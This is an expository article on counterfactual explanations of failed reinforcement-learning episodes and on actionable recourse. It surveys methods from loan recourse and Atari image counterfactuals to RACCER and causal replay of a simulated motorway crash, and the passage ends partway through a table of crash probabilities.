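# Counterfactual Explanations of Failure in Reinforcement Learning and Actionable Recourse

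## What a counterfactual explanation of a failed episode is

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives rewards that depend on the results, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. Researchers have trained agents this way to play games, control robots, plan medical treatment and drive cars, but the agents still fail. A counterfactual explanation of a failure describes what would have had to be different for the failure not to happen.

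Suppose that an automated car hits another vehicle on a motorway. An investigator might ask why the agent drove as it did, which of its actions was to blame, and what it should have done instead. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. The agent may have sped up because it was rewarded for speed throughout its training, which explains the behaviour but doesn't identify a mistake. Or a lane change four seconds before the impact may be to blame, but the investigator may still not know whether braking at that moment would have prevented the collision or only moved it. Researchers use counterfactuals to answer all three questions. The third has the strictest requirements, because the answer must consist of actions that the car could really have taken.

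### The crash as a Markov decision process

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) writes it as a tuple $\langle S, A, R, p \rangle$ of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function.

On the motorway, a state records the positions and speeds of the car and the vehicles around it. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, gave a simulated car five actions: move one lane left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on unchanged. The reward function scores each step. The documentation for the Farama Foundation's motorway simulator, *Highway*, lists default values of −1 for a collision, up to 0.4 for speed (nothing at 20 metres per second, the full amount at 30) and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. The default drive lasts 40 seconds, with one decision per second.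 The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The next state is uncertain because $s$ and $a$ don't determine what the other drivers will do.

The policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may name one action, $\pi(s) = a$, or give a probability to each. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

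$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less future rewards count than immediate ones. In most current work, the policy is a neural network. Gajcin and Dusparic's network is tiny, with two layers of 128 units, but nobody can tell from its weights why the agent changed lanes.

An episode, or trajectory, is the sequence of states the agent was in and actions it took during one run, $x_0, a_0, x_1, a_1, \dots, x_n$. After training, Gajcin and Dusparic's car crashed in 247 of 1,000 episodes, which is a high rate for a policy they describe as behaving well. A car on a real road would presumably fail less often and in more unusual ways.

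To call an episode failed, someone must first choose a failure function $F$. It sets $F(s) = 1$ if state $s$ counts as a failure and $F(s) = 0$ if it does not. A developer hunting for bugs might count only collisions. As Gajcin and Dusparic point out, an energy-conscious owner might also count wasted fuel, and a nervous passenger might count any speed above their liking. A failure function need not agree with the rewards. Under the Highway defaults, a car doing 30 metres per second in the right-hand lane earns the maximum reward, but the nervous passenger would count every moment at that speed as a failure. Because $F$ depends only on the current state, a wasteful journey can count as a failure only if the state records the fuel used so far.

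### From the closest possible world to the smallest change

Philosophers studied the meaning of "would have" sentences long before anyone applied them to software. On the similarity analysis, "if the car had braked, it would not have crashed" is true if the car avoids crashing in the possible worlds where it brakes and which are otherwise most like the actual one. A world where a tyre also bursts differs from the actual one more than braking requires, so a crash there does not count against the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) cites Todd (1964) as an early statement of this view and Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) as the best-known versions.

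Philosophers still disagree about what makes one world closer than another. Lewis first appealed to our ordinary sense of overall similarity, and critics responded with many counterexamples. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, asks how much weight each respect of similarity should carry. Anyone who writes a program to find the closest world has to choose a way to measure distance as a number.

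Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, brought the idea to automated decisions about people. In their example a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have offered the loan at £45,000. Their explanation has a fixed form: the system returned this score because certain variables had these values, and it would have returned that score had those variables had other values and everything else stayed the same. Ideally the values change as little as possible. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the search behind it as minimising

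$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

over altered inputs $x'$, where $f$ is the system, $x$ the actual input, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a measure of distance. The squared term pulls the output towards $y'$, the distance term keeps $x'$ near the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Lewis starts from a change (the car brakes) and asks what would follow, whereas Wachter and colleagues start from the result they want and look for the nearest change that yields it. They hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better one. One can find these explanations by varying the inputs and watching the output, without looking inside the model or having a theory of what causes what in the world. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that the smallest change may not be the most useful, since people cannot alter some variables,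 and they favoured offering several explanations.

A counterfactual explanation of a failed episode is the smallest change to the episode that reverses its outcome. Researchers differ over what may change. Some alter features of the state to produce a counterfactual state, such as the same motorway with the car one lane over. Others go back to an earlier state and change the actions from there, which produces a counterfactual action sequence. Gajcin and Dusparic's review lists other candidates, including the agent's goal, its ranking of objectives and events outside its control. For example, an explanation might be that the agent would have slowed down if it had ranked safety above speed. A developer choosing the weights in a reward function could use that explanation, but a person at the wheel could not.

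### Recourse, from a refused loan to a crashed car

Recourse means steps that someone can take to turn an unfavourable outcome into a favourable one. The standard case is again a refused loan. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, imagine an applicant who could win approval by cutting their credit cards from five to three, or by paying down a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or by opening both a savings and a retirement account. Becoming younger is not on the list. Formally, they look for the cheapest change $\delta$ to the applicant's features $x$ that flips the decision:

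$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{cost}(\delta; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + \delta) = +1,\ \ \delta \in A(x).$$

The set $A(x)$ contains only changes that this person could make. It excludes changes to age, and it allows an applicant to gain a doctorate but not lose one. An explanation is actionable if the person could make all of its changes. If no $\delta$ satisfies the conditions, the applicant has no recourse, and the method proves this. The search of Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, may propose changing something that cannot be changed, and its failure to find a feasible change does not prove that none exists.

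A list of feasible changes can still mislead. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the profile that would have got the loan from the actions that would have led to that profile. The lending model is enough to find the profile, but finding the actions also requires knowing their effects, because a new job changes income as well as job title. The survey uses a structural causal model for this, which is a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes.

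Most of this changes in reinforcement learning. A loan applicant can act while the bank's model stays the same, but in a motorway crash the agent is the one acting, and the people it harms mostly cannot. Avoiding the crash would have required actions that the agent's policy did not choose, so advice about those actions amounts to a criticism of the model, whereas advice to the applicant takes the model as given. An example in Gajcin and Dusparic's review is closer to the loan case. A player of the strategy game StarCraft wants to know why the agent did not attack, and the answer is that building an army first would have made attacking the best decision. Here the policy stays fixed and the steps change the situation it faces. Both kinds of advice are called recourse, but they require different computations.

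A loan decision is also a single step, while a crash ends a series of decisions, each of which alters the situation for the next. With five actions and one decision per second, the car could have driven the last five seconds in $5^5 = 3{,}125$ ways. Fewer of these are distinct at the edge of the road, where a lane change has the same effect as carrying on, according to *Actions*, the Farama Foundation's guide to the simulator's controls. The rules of the environment thus impose some of the limits that $A(x)$ imposes on the applicant. To be in another lane, the car has to steer there, and another vehicle may be in the way. A further choice is the horizon, the number of steps before the failure that the search may change. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest a few steps for a car crash, and months or even years for a failure in medicine.

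An episode also depends on chance, which covers everything random that the agent does not control, such as the weather or a driver ahead who brakes for no visible reason. Actions that would have avoided this crash may cause one tomorrow, if the gap in the next lane closes a second earlier. The applicant faces a mild form of this problem. Karimi and colleagues note that recommendations commonly assume a stationary world, in which what would have worked last year will work now. That assumption may be tolerable for a bank's lending criteria over a few months, but traffic changes every second.

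The applicant can apply again, but nobody can put the car back where it was five seconds before the impact, with the same vehicles around it, to see whether braking would have worked. A simulator makes this test possible if it can reproduce the chance events. After a crash on a real road, the claim that braking would have worked depends on a model of how the other drivers would have reacted, and deserves as much confidence as that model.

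### Who could use the advice

Developers, the obvious readers of these explanations, can run the simulator as often as they like and retrain the agent afterwards, so a counterfactual that fits only one episode may be enough to lead them to a bug. Gajcin and Dusparic hope that explanations will also show an expert who supervises the agent when to take over the controls. But a supervisor on the road has seconds to act and needs an explanation that also holds in the next similar situation. Gajcin and Dusparic also consider ordinary users who want to adjust an agent to their taste. These users all want to avoid a collision, but one might prefer to slow down and another, in a hurry, to change lanes, which is a reason to offer more than one alternative.

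The agent itself can also use the result. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a method for robots that handle objects. After a failed attempt, the system estimates the physical conditions it faced, computes which action would have done best under them, and starts its next attempt from that plan. In training, the method also sorts failures by regret, which the paper defines as the expected advantage of the best alternative over the action taken. Regret above zero means that a better action was available, while zero regret means that no action could have avoided the failure in that situation. In the second case, the robot is in the same position as an applicant whom Ustun and colleagues' method proves to have no recourse.

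People already use counterfactuals to think about their own mishaps, which is some reason to expect counterfactual explanations to help them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports psychological research on people such as pilots who, after narrowly avoiding an accident, thought about what they should have understood or done. People who reason this way persist longer and do better at related tasks, while those who dwell on how much worse things could have been do not improve. These people were reflecting on their own choices, though, and a supervisor reading about a neural network's choices may not learn as much.

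Research on whole failed episodes is still scarce. Saulières's survey, first posted in July 2025 and covering work up to 2024, counts 238 papers clearly within explainable reinforcement learning. Thirteen of them explain a sequence of behaviour, and six of those compare an episode with a counterfactual sequence. Two of the six take the alternative from a user's question, two compute it by dynamic programming, and ACTER finds it with an evolutionary algorithm. Saulières judges that the six come close to recourse but give no recommendations. Gajcin and Dusparic would presumably object, since they present ACTER's sequences as actionable advice. The disagreement would be about whether actions that would have prevented failure in one past episode count as a recommendation for the next.

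Not all the papers published since the survey's cut-off are about failure. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets users ask what would have happened if the agent had held a different action for some time, or behaved more conservatively throughout. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) uses counterfactual episodes to show that an agent did well: in Acrobot, a standard test task, every alternative to the selected episode took longer. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) does address failure, searching simulation runs for changes that would have avoided it. In August 2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) still described counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning as limited, and as applied only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. That overlooks ACTER's motorway, although this is also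 a simplified setting, a simulated road with five possible actions.

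## Explanations that change only the state, and why they give no guidance

The first counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning dealt with single states rather than episodes. Given a state in which the agent chose one action, they produced a slightly different state in which it should choose another. Such a counterfactual state can reveal a good deal about a policy, but it rarely shows how to avoid a failure, partly because of how researchers compute it.

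### Redrawing the screen of an Atari game

The earliest method comes from Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They explain agents that play Atari games from the screen image. In one example, from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but it moves right instead when one enemy is erased from the screen.

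They divide a trained agent's neural network into two parts. The first part, which is every layer except the last, turns the screen $s$ into a vector $z$ of 256 numbers. The last layer turns $z$ into a probability for each action, $\pi(z)$. To collect training data, they let the agent play for 25 million steps, with some random moves, and record each screen with the agent's action probabilities.

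An encoder $E$ then learns to compress the screen to 16 numbers, and a generator $G$ learns to redraw it from those numbers and the action probabilities. The loss is the difference between the redrawn screen and the original, averaged over the data:

$$L_{AE} = \lVert G(E(s), \pi(z)) - s \rVert_2^2$$

With this loss alone, the generator ignores $\pi(z)$, because $E(s)$ already holds everything it needs. So Olson and colleagues add a discriminator $D$, which learns to guess the action probabilities from $E(s)$, and they train the encoder to defeat it:

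$$L_D = \lVert D(E(s)) - \pi(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad L_{Adv} = -\lambda\, H(D(E(s)))$$

$H$ is entropy, which is highest when the discriminator's predicted probabilities are spread evenly over all the actions. The encoder learns to leave out information that reveals the action, so the generator has to get it from $\pi(z)$. Changing $\pi(z)$ then changes the parts of the screen related to the choice of action. If $\lambda$ is too large, the screens look unrealistic, and if it is too small, they hardly change.

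The obvious next step would be to set the probability of the desired action $a'$ to 1 and redraw the screen. But real agents seldom produce such a vector, and the pictures come out badly. A fourth loss therefore trains another pair of networks, a Wasserstein auto-encoder, to map $z$ into a smoother space of 128 numbers ($E_W$) and back ($D_W$). Points in this space are more likely to correspond to states the agent could be in. Gradient descent then looks for

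$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w}\ \lVert z_w - E_W(z) \rVert_2^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_W(z_w), a')\bigr)$$

The first term keeps the new point close to the original, and the second falls as the probability of $a'$ rises, much as in Wachter and colleagues' search. Decoding $z_w^*$ gives new action probabilities, which the generator combines with the original $E(s)$ to produce the counterfactual state $s'$.

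The search makes $a'$ likely given the internal vector, but the last step is weak because no loss measures whether the agent would choose $a'$ when it receives the finished picture as input.

### Translating a state from one action to another

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether agents chose the intended action when shown pictures made by Olson and colleagues' method. In Space Invaders, they did so on only 17 or 18% of the pictures, about what a random choice among the six available actions would give. In Pac-Man, with five actions, the figure was between 20 and 28%.

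Their own method treats each action as a category of image. All the states in which the agent would choose action $a_i$ form a domain, $A_i = \{s : \pi(s) = a_i\}$, and the method produces a counterfactual by translating a state from one domain to another. Just as image-translation software that turns a horse into a zebra should change the animal but not the background, the network should change whatever matters to the agent's choice and leave the rest of the screen alone.

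Huber and colleagues build on StarGAN, an existing network for translating among several domains. The generator takes a state and a target action and outputs the new state, $G(s, a')$. A discriminator learns both to tell real states from generated ones and to predict which action the agent would take in a state. The generator minimises

$$L_G = L_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))\bigr] + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1\bigr]$$

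The first term penalises states that do not look like real game states. The second penalises states that the discriminator does not classify as ones where the agent would choose $a'$. Olson and colleagues' generator had no such penalty. The third translates the new state back to the original action and compares the result with the original screen, which discourages needless changes.

The training data matter too. A trained agent repeats itself and uses some actions far more than others, so Huber and colleagues removed duplicates and moves made at random, and balanced the number of examples per action. Without this cleaning, the share of pictures that changed one Pac-Man agent's action as intended fell from 59 to 45%. With the cleaned data, the method succeeded in 46 to 70% of cases, depending on the agent. It needs no access to the agent's network and makes a picture in about a hundredth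 of a second. Still, for some agents about half of the explanations are false because the agent would not take the action stated in the caption.

These agents take in the last four frames of the game, which lets them detect motion, but the generator draws only one. To see how the agent responds, Huber and colleagues copy the drawn frame four times, so the agent sees a scene in which nothing moves. This matters especially for failures, because the explanation leaves out which way the ghosts were heading and how the agent came to be near them.

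Both methods are now mostly of historical interest, although people still use an adapted form of the second. Saulières found only five methods that explain through counterfactual states, and reproduces a Ms. Pac-Man screen, made with Olson and colleagues' method, that is meant to show when the agent would move left but has no Ms. Pac-Man in it. Some newer work changes actions instead of states. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for alternative action sequences where each action is a quantity, such as a dose, rather than a choice from a list.

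In August 2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* presented a software library called EARL, which includes a version of GANterfactual-RL for numerical states. The test case is a five-station simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, where an agent decides how many bikes to move between stations. The state has 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station and the weather. GANterfactual-RL took more than half a day to train, then produced a counterfactual in under a millisecond. But 18% of the states it generated broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold, and on average it changed 69% of the features. An operator learns very little from a counterfactual that changes about 26 features. The library's other three methods are variants of RACCER, which works with actions.

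### The lane that was not free

Gajcin and Dusparic use a car crash to argue against state explanations. The agent's car has hit another vehicle, and two counterfactual states avoid the collision, one with the car in the lane to its left and the other in the lane to its right. They are equally simple, and a measure of distance between states gives no reason to prefer either. But another vehicle occupied the left lane, so the car could only have moved right. Neither counterfactual state shows this. An investigator has to check where the other vehicles were in the seconds before the crash. The final positions and speeds might allow a rough guess, but the final state does not record when other drivers braked or changed lanes.

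One problem is that the agent may have had no way to reach the counterfactual state. Gajcin and Dusparic give a clearer example from chess. They used an existing counterfactual method to look for a position in which a certain rook move would be best. It returned a position that looks much like the one on the board, but no sequence of legal moves leads to it. Methods that ignore the rules of the environment will sometimes propose states that the agent cannot reach.

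Even when the agent could have reached the counterfactual state, the explanation does not show how. The right lane was open, but the counterfactual state does not show when the car should have steered or whether it should have slowed down first. Similar states can also be many steps apart. In a grid world, a square on the other side of a wall differs from the agent's own by a single coordinate, but the agent may have to go a long way around to reach it. The distance between features, which both image methods try to keep small, is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to get from one state to the other.

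The methods of Olson and Huber also explain the agent's choice of action, not the outcome. They can show a road on which the agent would have braked, but not whether braking would have prevented the crash. The crash example is therefore a little unfair to them, since its two counterfactual states avoid a collision and neither method is designed to find such states. But the methods still do not give useful advice to someone who wants to avoid the next crash, because that person cares about the outcome.

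Gajcin and Dusparic responded by redefining counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning. They distinguish the variable, which the explanation changes, from the score, which changes as a result. Existing methods had borrowed both from image classification, using state features as the variable and a single action as the score. Gajcin and Dusparic allow five kinds of variable: state features, the agent's goal, its preferences among objectives, outside events, and the social expectations placed on it. The score can be an action, a plan or a whole policy, which makes fifteen kinds of explanation. For example, a passenger puzzled by an automated taxi's detour might learn that the taxi is going to pick up someone else, and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the present passenger. But all three scores describe what the agent does, so none of them covers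 an outcome such as a crash.

They also revise the standards for a good counterfactual. Distance should reflect the steps between two states as well as the difference in their features, and recourse should consist of actions that the environment allows. The second requirement helps because the environment already contains rules of cause and effect. A search that uses only the agent's real actions cannot move the car without also moving the traffic. Lending has no such simulator, so somebody has to write down the causal rules.

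### The nearest profile and the cheapest action

Methods such as that of Ustun and colleagues look for a change $\delta$ to a loan applicant's features $x$ such that an applicant with features $x + \delta$ would get the loan. This assumes that the applicant can change some features while all the others stay the same. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) prove that acting on the nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to produce $x + \delta$ only if the features the person changes have no effect on other features.

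They propose to search over interventions instead. An intervention $I$ sets one or more variables to new values, and the rest then adjust according to a structural causal model. If $x_I$ is the profile after everything has adjusted, the problem becomes

$$\min_{I}\ \mathrm{cost}(I; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_I) = +1$$

The applicant pays only for what they do, and not for the changes that follow from it.

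In their example, an applicant earns \$75,000 a year and has \$25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least \$225,000. The applicant's total is $75{,}000 + 5 \times 25{,}000 = 200{,}000$, which is \$25,000 short. The nearest counterfactual is an extra \$5,000 in the bank.

Suppose, however, that people in this world save 30% of their salary, so that

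$$\text{balance} = 0.3 \times \text{salary} + u$$

where $u$ stands for everything else that affects this person's balance. To predict the effect of a rise, one first works out $u$ from the facts: $25{,}000 - 0.3 \times 75{,}000 = 2{,}500$. Then one sets the salary to its new value and recalculates the balance, keeping $u$ the same. With a salary of \$85,000, the balance becomes $0.3 \times 85{,}000 + 2{,}500 = 28{,}000$, and the total is $85{,}000 + 5 \times 28{,}000 = 225{,}000$. The applicant gets the loan.

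Karimi and colleagues count \$5,000 in extra savings as about twice as much effort as a \$10,000 pay rise. They divide each change by the range of values that the feature takes, and salaries vary more than balances do. The twofold difference implies that four dollars of salary count for about as much as one dollar of savings. The two options compare as follows on that scale.

| Advice | Resulting salary and balance | Distance from present profile | Cost to the applicant |
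|---|---|---|---|
| Add \$5,000 to the balance | \$75,000 and \$30,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Raise the salary by \$10,000 | \$85,000 and \$28,000 | 5,500 | 2,500 |

The rise changes both features, so it leads to a profile further from the present one. But it takes half as much effort, because the extra \$3,000 in savings follows by itself. A search for the nearest profile would never select it.

Neglecting these effects can also make advice fail outright. In another of their examples, a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield there. The higher field is also colder, so the yield may not improve. They also compared the two kinds of advice on real German credit data, using causal equations they estimated by regression, for 50 applicants the model had turned down. The actions taken from nearest counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort with one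 type of lending model and 65% more with another.

The cheaper advice depends on the accuracy of the equation behind it. An applicant who got the rise and spent all of it would reach a total of \$210,000, and the lender would refuse again. In reinforcement learning, the simulator replaces the equation. It predicts that a car which moves right also ends up closer to the lorry in that lane, but this prediction is reliable only if the simulated lorry behaves like a real one.

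### What the pictures were for

Olson and colleagues wanted a tool for acceptance testing and never promised advice. With it, someone about to use an agent could replay its games, stop at important moments and see which parts of the screen affect its choices. Olson and colleagues say explicitly that they do not try to explain the long-term effects of following a policy.

A counterfactual state does not need to be reachable to help a developer find a defect in an agent. To test one method, researchers trained a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. It scored almost as well as a normal agent, and people could not identify it by watching it play, but non-experts who saw the counterfactual states picked it out more often than those who did not. Huber and colleagues' pictures also reveal the defect, because the ship changes in the pictures for the normal agent but not in those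 for the blind one. Such explanations show a developer what to repair, but they do not guide a driver, or an agent, that has to act within the situation.

The reply is weaker for the original method than for its successor. If the agent does not choose $a'$ in the altered picture, the alterations are doubtful evidence of what it responds to. Huber and colleagues suggest that the blind agent was still easy to spot because the encoder is good at separating information relevant to the choice of action from the rest. That may be enough to find an object that an agent ignores altogether, but it is less likely to show how the agent weighs what it does see.

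A better understanding of the agents also did not lead to better decisions about them. Huber and colleagues asked participants which object mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents. Those who saw the new counterfactuals got 1.65 of the three right on average, compared with 0.8 for those who saw none. But they were no better at choosing which agent to use for a high score or a long game. The researchers think this choice also requires knowledge of Pac-Man, where an agent that hunts ghosts can outscore one that survives longer.

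### When the state is a setting

An explanation that changes only the state does give guidance when the state consists of settings that someone controls. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) explain why robots fail to stack one cube on another. They used 20,000 simulated attempts to learn a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables affect which, with a table of probabilities for each. The variables were the sideways and front-to-back offsets between the cubes, the height from which the robot drops the upper cube, and the cubes' colours. The offsets and the height affected success, but the colours did not.

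Their method divides each variable into intervals, such as drop heights from 4.5 to 5.9 centimetres. After a failure, it tries moving each variable to every other interval, then every combination of two such changes, and so on, until the network predicts success with a probability above 0.8. In one example, the robot dropped the cube from 5 centimetres with a sideways offset of 1.5, which gave it a 58% chance of success. Lowering the drop by one interval, to between 3.2 and 4.5 centimetres, raises the chance to 91%, so the explanation is that the robot dropped the cube from too high. Moving the cube closer to the centre would also have worked, and the method returns whichever change it tries first.

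This explanation avoids the problems of the motorway example. The robot can choose any drop height directly, without finding a route or avoiding another vehicle, and the search aims at a successful stack rather than a different decision. But Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro explain a single movement using a causal model of the task, not a series of decisions made by a reinforcement-learning policy. Some of the advice is also harder to follow than the rest. They attribute misplaced cubes to inaccurate sensors and motors, and a robot that missed the centre for that reason can lower its arm but cannot simply decide to hit the centre next time. It may also need to go below the height given in the explanation, because stacking on two real robots began to fail from lower heights than in the simulation, at around 2 or 3.5 centimetres.

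A person may also control parts of the state that the agent does not. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) addresses users who cannot retrain a robot but can rearrange the room. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Singh and colleagues train a second model on the same experience in reverse order, so that it predicts the earlier state from the later one. The user names the action they wanted. The world model predicts the state that action would have led to, and the reversed model works back from there to a state in which the agent would have chosen the action.

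In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated agent failed to make coffee because somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object. People who saw the state the agent had expected were better at identifying what had been tampered with. In principle they could then put it back, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers had also deliberately trained the agent to depend on one fixed layout, which makes a misplaced object an unusually clear cause of failure. The same kind of explanation would be useless to a driver on a motorway, because the driver cannot rearrange the traffic.

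### RACCER: a route from the present state

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, keep the aim of the earlier methods, a state $x'$ in which the agent would choose $a'$, but search for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads there from the present state $x$. Every state they find comes with a route. They judge a route by three measures, all of which should be small:

$$R = \text{number of actions in } A$$

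$$F = 1 - \prod_{i} p(a_i \mid x_i)$$

$$S = 1 - P\bigl[\text{the agent chooses } a' \text{ in } x' \mid x' \text{ reached by } A\bigr]$$

$R$, which Gajcin and Dusparic call reachability, favours short routes. $F$, or fidelity, favours routes that the agent would probably take, where $p(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability of each action, calculated from the agent's estimates of its value. Suppose an agent would have gone to the door if it had already picked up the red key, but it always prefers the blue one. An explanation that mentions the red key is true but gives little information about this agent. $S$ measures the risk that chance events along the route prevent the intended result. They estimate it by simulating each route ten times and counting how often the agent ends up choosing $a'$.

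The loss is a weighted sum, $L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$, with $R$ scaled between 0 and 1. To minimise it, the algorithm grows a tree from the current state, in which each node is a state and each branch an action. In every round it descends from the root, balancing branches that have scored well against branches it has rarely tried. At the node where it stops, it simulates all the available actions, scores the resulting states and updates the scores of the nodes above. An action can have several random outcomes, so it may lead to more than one new node. After 300 rounds the algorithm discards the states in which the agent would not choose $a'$ and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss.

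Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon while trees grow back in its way. In the other, it crosses a frozen lake, where the ice sometimes stops it from moving. They looked for each of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals among the states that the agent could reach from its current state, and gave the worst possible score, 1, to any they could not find. GANterfactual-RL's average reachability score was 0.98 in the first world and 1.0 in the second, so it produced almost nothing that the agent could reach. RACCER scored 0.13 and 0.15. The comparison favours RACCER, because RACCER optimises this measure and GANterfactual-RL was built for images, not small grids. Even so, the result is the most direct evidence that unreachable states are a common problem.

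RACCER found a counterfactual in 75% of cases in the dragon world and 81% on the lake, whereas GANterfactual-RL always produced one. In 80 of the 123 dragon-world cases where RACCER found none, none existed, because a well-trained agent would never have chosen the target action. If the dragon is in the rightmost column, for instance, the agent never has a reason to go left. Returning nothing is better in such cases than inventing a state, but an empty result doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists, since the search also missed 43 that did. In a user study, people who had seen RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions slightly better.

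RACCER offers recourse for the future only. Psychologists call a statement such as "if you raise your income, you will get the loan" prefactual, and one such as "if your income had been higher, you would have got it" counterfactual. For a loan, the two are nearly equivalent. In an episode, they start from different points. RACCER works forward from the present state, so it can't offer recourse after a crash, when no further steps are possible.

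Starting the search five seconds before the crash would not make it diagnose the failure either. The fidelity measure ranks actions higher when the agent was likely to take them anyway, but diagnosing the crash requires considering actions the agent should have taken and did not. The search also still ends when the agent would choose a particular action, whether or not that action prevents the collision.

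The 2026 library includes a variant, RACCER-Rewind, that returns to a state several steps earlier and changes the actions from there. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best action sequences found so far. In the bike-sharing simulation, it took 71 seconds per explanation, compared with 35 for a forward-looking variant that also uses an evolutionary algorithm and 191 for the original tree search. All the states it proposed obeyed the rules of the simulation. However, it keeps RACCER's three measures and still searches for changes that would lead to a different decision in the present. An operator can learn from it which earlier transfers would have led the agent to move bikes elsewhere today, but not which ones would have kept a station from running out of bikes.

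## Replaying an episode with its chance events held fixed

Finding out which transfers would have kept a bike station stocked, or which manoeuvre would have prevented the crash, requires running the episode again with different actions. Everything outside the agent's control should stay the same, including which cyclists turned up that morning and the other driver's braking. If chance events change too, a better result could come from them or from the new actions.

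### Why the transition probabilities are not enough

An investigator who knows the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ can calculate how often braking in a given state leads to a crash. This is an average over all drives that reach that state, so it doesn't take into account the evidence that the crash under investigation provides about the chance events in that particular drive.

Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, imagine a court case about a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. The court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if the insurer had paid. Simulating many patients with full cover gives the same probability for every such patient, however soon she died after the refusal. But a woman who died soon after the refusal probably had a more aggressive cancer than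 one who died two years later, so scans would have been less likely to save her.

Suppose that in a certain state on the motorway, keeping speed leads to a crash with probability 0.5, and braking with probability 0.2. The agent kept its speed and crashed. On the next drive that reaches this state, braking would avoid a crash with probability 0.8, but the probability that it would have avoided this crash may be different. Whatever made keeping speed end in a crash, perhaps a driver ahead who stopped suddenly, may also have made braking more dangerous than usual.

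### Inferring the luck, then changing the action

To keep the chance events fixed, a model has to represent them separately from the actions. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, do this by treating the decision process as a structural causal model (SCM). For an MDP, the equations are

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t)$$

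The noise $u_t$ stands for every chance event at step $t$. The function $f$ determines the next state from the current state, the action and the noise. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the total probability of the noise values for which $f(s, a, u) = s'$.

A counterfactual computation then takes three steps, for which *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the standard names:

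1. Abduction: infer which noise values could have produced what happened, and how probable each one is.
2. Action: replace the action taken with the alternative.
3. Prediction: put the inferred noise and the new action into $f$, and compute the result.

The calculation of the loan applicant's savings after a pay rise followed the same steps, but only one value of $u$ fitted the facts. Many different events could have caused a crash, so the answer here is usually a probability.

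Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, define the counterfactual transition probability as

$$\tilde P_t(\tilde s' \mid \tilde s, \tilde a) = P\bigl(f(\tilde s, \tilde a, U_t) = \tilde s' \,\bigm|\, f(s_t, a_t, U_t) = s_{t+1}\bigr)$$

in the notation used here. The condition on the right is the transition that really happened. The alternative state $\tilde s$ may differ from the actual state $s_t$, because an earlier change may already have put the car somewhere else. Linking these probabilities from the first step to the last gives a counterfactual MDP. Its probabilities vary from step to step, since each step had its own luck. If no action changes, it reproduces the episode exactly, whereas an ordinary simulation of the same actions could end differently.

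### Would braking have avoided the crash?

With two actions and two outcomes, there are only four kinds of chance event. The table gives their probabilities in three causal models, all of which fit the known crash rates.

| What the chance events lead to | Shared luck | Independent luck | Opposed luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash either way | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Crash only at constant speed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
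| Crash only when braking | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No crash either way | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
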